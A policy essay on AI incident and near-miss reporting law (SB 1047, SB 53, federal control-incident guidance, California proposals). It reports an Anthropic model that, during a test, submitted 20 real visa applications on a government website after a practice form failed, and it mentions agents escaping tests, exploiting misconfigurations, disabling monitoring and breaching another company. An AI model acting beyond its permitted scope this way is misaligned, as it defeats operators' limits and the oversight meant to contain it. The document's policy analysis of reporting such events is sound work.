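In 2026 an Anthropic model filed 20 real applications for American visas that nobody had asked it to file. It was supposed to fill out a practice copy of a government form for a test, Hoefer writes. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and submitted that instead. It filed one application in May and 19 in August, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Revises AI Evaluations After Visa Applications, False Homicide Tip* (2026). All were incomplete, and the department processed none of them and reported no compromise of its systems. Anthropic itself told the government about the episode and has since changed how it runs such tests.

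SB 1047 would not have required a report of this incident. The model did something nobody had requested, but 20 incomplete visa forms do not make mass casualties or $500 million of damage more likely. SB 53 does not require a report either, because nobody was hurt and the model did not deceive its developer. Still, the model used the real page because the practice page was broken, and the same behavior could do far more damage if the practice page imitated a bank's payment system. SB 1047 would have required reports of some events that had not yet hurt anyone, while its successors mostly require reports only after an injury.

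### Close calls and rising risk

Wei and Heim define a near miss as an event that could have caused harm but did not. They distinguish near misses from "issues", which are flaws or conditions that could lead to an incident but have not yet.

Under SB 1047, reporting depended instead on whether the event had raised the risk of a critical harm. Suppose an intruder copies the weights of a dangerous model and keeps them on a disk. SB 1047 would have required a report of this theft, which is not a close call because the thief could still run the model. If the developer's defenses had stopped the intruder before he reached the weights, that would have been a close call. SB 1047 would probably not have required a report, because the model would have been no more dangerous than before.

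Officials need to hear about stolen model weights quickly so that they can warn others or help find the thief. A report of a failed attempt is useful mainly for learning and would lose little value if it arrived a month later, unless the same method would work against other developers. A 72-hour deadline therefore suits stolen weights much better than close calls in general.

### What other industries learn from close calls

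Serious accidents are rare, so an agency that hears only about accidents learns slowly. Wei and Heim cite a hospital study in which 82% of reported safety incidents did no harm, 18% did minor or temporary harm and fewer than 1% did major harm. By another estimate, there are up to 300 near misses for every harmful event.

Nobody knows whether AI has similar ratios, and Wei and Heim make their argument conditional on AI having them. Officials can also learn about disasters from close calls only if the two have the same causes. Wei and Heim cite research suggesting that reducing near misses can reduce harmful events too. That is plausible for the visa applications, because the model could repeat its mistake on a website where the consequences would be worse. It is less plausible when an agent leaves a rented server running, because officials can learn little about catastrophes from a mistake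 that only wastes money.

Aviation is the most encouraging example. NASA's confidential reporting system for pilots and other aviation workers has collected more than two million reports since 1975. According to Wei and Heim, it regularly produces hazard warnings and has turned up information that no other source had. This is good evidence that people will report close calls under the right conditions, though the number of reports does not show how many crashes the system prevented. The nuclear, chemical, energy and construction industries also collect near-miss reports.

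Wei and Heim cite a 2023 study that comes closer to measuring an effect. It found that when states made companies report data breaches to the attorney general, identity theft complaints fell by an average of 10.1%, perhaps because the laws deterred unsafe practices. A data breach resembles a theft of model weights in that the thief already has the stolen material, but the victims may not suffer until months later. The finding therefore supports SB 1047's approach to stolen weights more directly than it supports reporting near misses.

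### GovAI's recommendations

GovAI's September 2026 brief recommends that mandatory reporting cover near misses, as well as incidents that models cause during training, evaluation and internal use. The events of 2026 support the second recommendation particularly well, because the Hugging Face breach and the visa applications both began in developers' own tests.

The brief also deals with what happens after a report arrives. It recommends:

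- independent investigations of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses;
- more reliable ways to trace an agent to whoever runs it;
- rules on which data developers must preserve;
- plans to fix the failures, with follow-up checks and lessons shared across the industry.

A report of a close call is of little use unless someone works out why it happened, and nobody can do that if the developer has deleted the logs. GovAI points out that the European rules do not require an outside investigation or make developers routinely share lessons. Adding close calls to the law without requirements like these could leave officials with a long list of events they cannot explain.

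### Unclear thresholds and too many reports

Developers can usually tell whether an incident has injured someone, but they have much more trouble judging whether one nearly did, because that depends on what could have happened but did not.

Companies have exploited rules vaguer than SB 53's. When American rules left it unclear which documents on safety defects carmakers had to hand over, manufacturers gave regulators confusing answers and denied that the faults they were asked about were related to safety. According to Wei and Heim, one later issued a recall for the faults regulators had identified. Precise rules can leave gaps too. Some states exempted encrypted data from their breach laws, and companies then failed to report thefts in which the encryption key was also taken. Complaints about data breaches fell by 13.1% in the states that closed this gap. This is an argument for careful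 drafting, and also against SB 53's injury requirement.

The number of reports could be a bigger problem. If there were 300 near misses for each harmful event, ten harmful events a year would come with 3,000 close calls. AI agents could easily exceed that, because a developer can run thousands of them at once and each can try a forbidden step many times an hour. NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), voluntary federal guidelines from October, advises developers to expect agents to "frequently locate and exploit misconfigurations and vulnerabilities". If every blocked attempt counted as a close call, the important reports would be very hard to find.

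Part of the solution is to count causes instead of events. The visa applications apparently came from one weakness in one kind of test, so a single report with the number of applications would have been more informative to officials than 20 separate forms.

Reports also cost money to write and to read. Wei and Heim note that the burden of filing discourages reporting. They also note that in cybersecurity, 22 federal agencies have created at least 45 reporting requirements, some of which overlap. AI developers will soon have reporting duties in California, New York and Europe, so a common form would save them work. Ziosi and colleagues list how to sort incident information among the early choices that will shape California's system for years. That choice becomes much more important if the state starts asking for reports of close calls.

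### The risks of a detailed report

A report that explains how an agent got past a safeguard could help someone else do the same. Wei and Heim observe that sharing information about security vulnerabilities is risky, whereas sharing information about safety hazards is critical to learning. These two kinds of information are harder to separate in AI. A company can often patch a flaw in ordinary software, but a model's bad behavior is probabilistic and harder to remove. A report describing a successful method might therefore remain dangerous long after the developer files it.

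Hackers would have good reason to target an agency that held hundreds of detailed descriptions of close calls. The confidentiality rules in SB 53 and the RAISE Act keep the reports from journalists but would not stop a foreign intelligence service from stealing them. The agency could reduce the risk by asking only which control failed, how often, and whether other developers are likely to have the same weakness. The developer could keep the exact method that defeated the control on its own systems unless an investigator needed it.

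A duty to report close calls could also lead companies to keep worse records. Wei and Heim cite research finding that firms may deliberately document less if they fear that others will use the documents in court. This danger is greater for close calls than for accidents, which usually leave a victim. The only evidence of a close call may be a log file. GovAI's rules on preserving data would help, as would a safe harbor for companies that report promptly.

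Industry resistance is another obstacle. Technology companies, led by the trade group TechNet, opposed a separate California bill on AI systems that run critical infrastructure. In its analysis of the bill, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection wrote that the companies' principal concern appeared to have gone away once the bill no longer contained an incident reporting system. One bill is limited evidence, but it suggests that a proposal to report close calls would meet strong opposition.

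### How the federal guidance defines a close call

NIST, NSA and CISA, the federal agencies for technical standards, signals intelligence and cybersecurity, avoid some of these problems by asking whether an AI agent broke limits set by its operator. They use the administration's term for advanced AI, "super intelligence", or SI. An "SI control incident" occurs when one or more agents, without being instructed to, take significant actions that compromise the policies, controls or security measures that limit the task or ensure human oversight. It can happen during development, evaluation or use, and it does not require an outside victim.

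The guidance defines a near miss as an event that did not become a control incident but created a "reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk" of one. Under Wei and Heim's different definition, the visa applications were a near miss because they could have done harm and apparently did none. Under the federal definition, they look like a full control incident, as Hoefer also concludes, because the model left the practice environment and dealt with a real government website. They would have been a near miss under that definition if the model had found the real form but a network filter had stopped it from submitting anything.

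A developer can apply this test more easily than SB 1047's, since it only needs to know what it had allowed the agent to do, not how much more likely a catastrophe had become. However, the limits can be implicit, so people could disagree about what the operator had meant to allow. The guidance also does not define how large an action must be to count as "significant". The agencies want developers to score the severity of incidents, but they list severity scores as an area for future work. Until those scores exist, a company that followed the guidance would have to decide for itself which of its agents' many small transgressions to report.

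The federal definition covers more agent misbehavior than SB 1047's because it does not require a link to a disaster, but it covers fewer attacks by people. If an agent obeys malicious instructions that someone hid in a web page, the agencies treat its actions as instructed, so the attack is not primarily a control incident. An outsider's theft of model weights is a cybersecurity incident because the AI system is the target rather than the source. The guidance alone would therefore be a poor substitute for SB 53's reporting rule, which covers weight thefts that lead to an injury, because the California Legislature requires a substantially equivalent standard.

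The last three of the guidance's ten voluntary practices are to coordinate with affected parties, notify the government and share information publicly. The practice on affected parties fills a gap in SB 1047, which would not have required Anthropic to tell the State Department about the applications even if they had been reportable.

The White House has taken a firmer line. Curi, Caputo and Fried (2026), in *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate*, link its demand for disclosure to Anthropic's reports of incidents involving government systems. According to Hoefer, the White House task force is looking at a broader group of events than the guidance covers, including hacks and jailbreaks. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), a November bulletin about a meeting of more than 400 people, lists sharing incident information and dividing responsibilities among developers,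 deployers and users as areas for future work.

### Compulsory reports for some events and voluntary ones for the rest

In the industries that Wei and Heim studied, compulsory reporting generally covers severe events such as deaths and serious injuries, while near-miss reporting tends to be voluntary. In 2024, Dixon and Frase proposed a similar mix for AI. This would limit the number of compulsory reports and still give engineers a way to report worrying observations when no law requires it.

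Companies may not volunteer anything under this arrangement, though. American railroads have a confidential system modeled on aviation's, also run by NASA, but only 23 of about 800 railroad companies joined, and some of those left because they thought it was ineffective. AI companies could also decline to take part. Wei and Heim point out that AI developers compete fiercely, have been reluctant to share technical information and have almost no labor unions, which help run some of aviation's voluntary programs.

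Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025) describes a voluntary agreement among leading AI companies, including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, to share information about exploitable flaws, threats involving unauthorized access to models, and capabilities that could do large-scale harm. The institute found the details of how the companies use the agreement unclear. Even if the agreement works well, it does not ensure that officials also receive this information.

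Voluntary reporting is a poor way to learn about stolen weights or an agent that has broken into another company. These events are serious, fairly easy to recognize and dangerous before anyone gets hurt, so a short list of incidents that developers must report could include them without producing too many reports. Wei and Heim suggest that the most severe incidents may call for reporting in phases, with a brief early notice and the details later. That would make a 72-hour deadline manageable.

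The law could require much less for close calls that the developer has contained. Legislators could add a count of control incidents, with a short description of each cause, to the risk summaries that large developers already send Cal OES, normally every three months. The visa applications would have taken up only a few lines in such a summary. Reporting anything smaller could remain voluntary.

### Proposals to widen California's law

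On August 21, 2026, a month after acknowledging the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, which it had opposed. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* that the company wants the law to cover frontier models still in training or evaluation, and developers to monitor those models for potential serious incidents. Such an incident would be behavior that "could bypass a third party's security controls" and expose that party's confidential information.

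OpenAI's proposal covers a few close calls, because the word "could" would bring in some failed attempts. The monitoring would also help shorten the delay before discovery, which no reporting deadline limits. But the definition fits the Hugging Face breach much better than most other incidents. It would leave out the visa applications, because the model used a public form and did not have to get past any security. It would also leave out stolen weights and an agent that disables its own developer's monitoring. If legislators added OpenAI's category to SB 53's list, the law's existing deadlines of 15 days, or 24 hours for an imminent danger to life, would apply.

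Newsom issued Executive Order N-9-26 on September 18. Kuang describes it in *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies* (2026) as reviving parts of the bill he had vetoed two years earlier, including a "kill switch" for dangerous models. The State of California's text gave the Government Operations Agency until November 16 to advise him on the feasibility and likely effect of several changes to the law. One was to make "a range of loss-of-control incidents" reportable, including those that large developers had recently disclosed. This would presumably cover agents that escape a test environment or break into another company, even if nobody gets hurt, but it would not obviously cover a person who steals a model's weights. The order did not change any reporting rules or propose a new deadline for developers.

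The agency's report, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, came out on November 18. According to the Governor of California's summary, it proposes expanding "safety incident reporting," that companies have verified plans for shutting down their models, and that the state have the power to order an immediate shutdown in an emergency. The summary does not list the events to add or set a deadline. The shutdown power would make early reports more useful. Under SB 1047, an Attorney General who learned of an escaped model would have had to go to court to stop it, whereas an official with shutdown authority could act the same day. But developers might also become more reluctant to report, since a candid account of a close call could lead the state to shut down their best model.

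| Event | SB 1047 | SB 53 today | OpenAI's request | Federal guidance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A model files real visa applications during a test | Not reportable | Not reportable | Not reportable | Probably a control incident |
| A filter stops the model just before it files one | Not reportable | Not reportable | Not reportable | Probably a near miss |
| An agent breaks into a company and copies confidential files, injuring nobody | Reportable if it demonstrably raises the risk of a critical harm | Generally not reportable | Reportable | Control incident |
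| An outsider steals a dangerous model's weights but has not used them | Reportable | Not reportable | Not reportable | Cybersecurity incident, not a control incident |

By early December 2026, California had not enacted any of these changes to SB 53's reporting duty, so the law's original definition and deadlines still applied. New York had not passed the RAISE Act 2.0 either.

Newsom has signed SB 813, which creates a framework for certifying independent organizations that assess AI models for safety risks, and AB 1405, which creates a state register of AI auditors. The executive order requires the Government Operations Agency to publish the application procedures for these organizations by May 1, 2027. The organizations could eventually carry out the investigations that GovAI wants, but someone would first have to tell them about the close calls.
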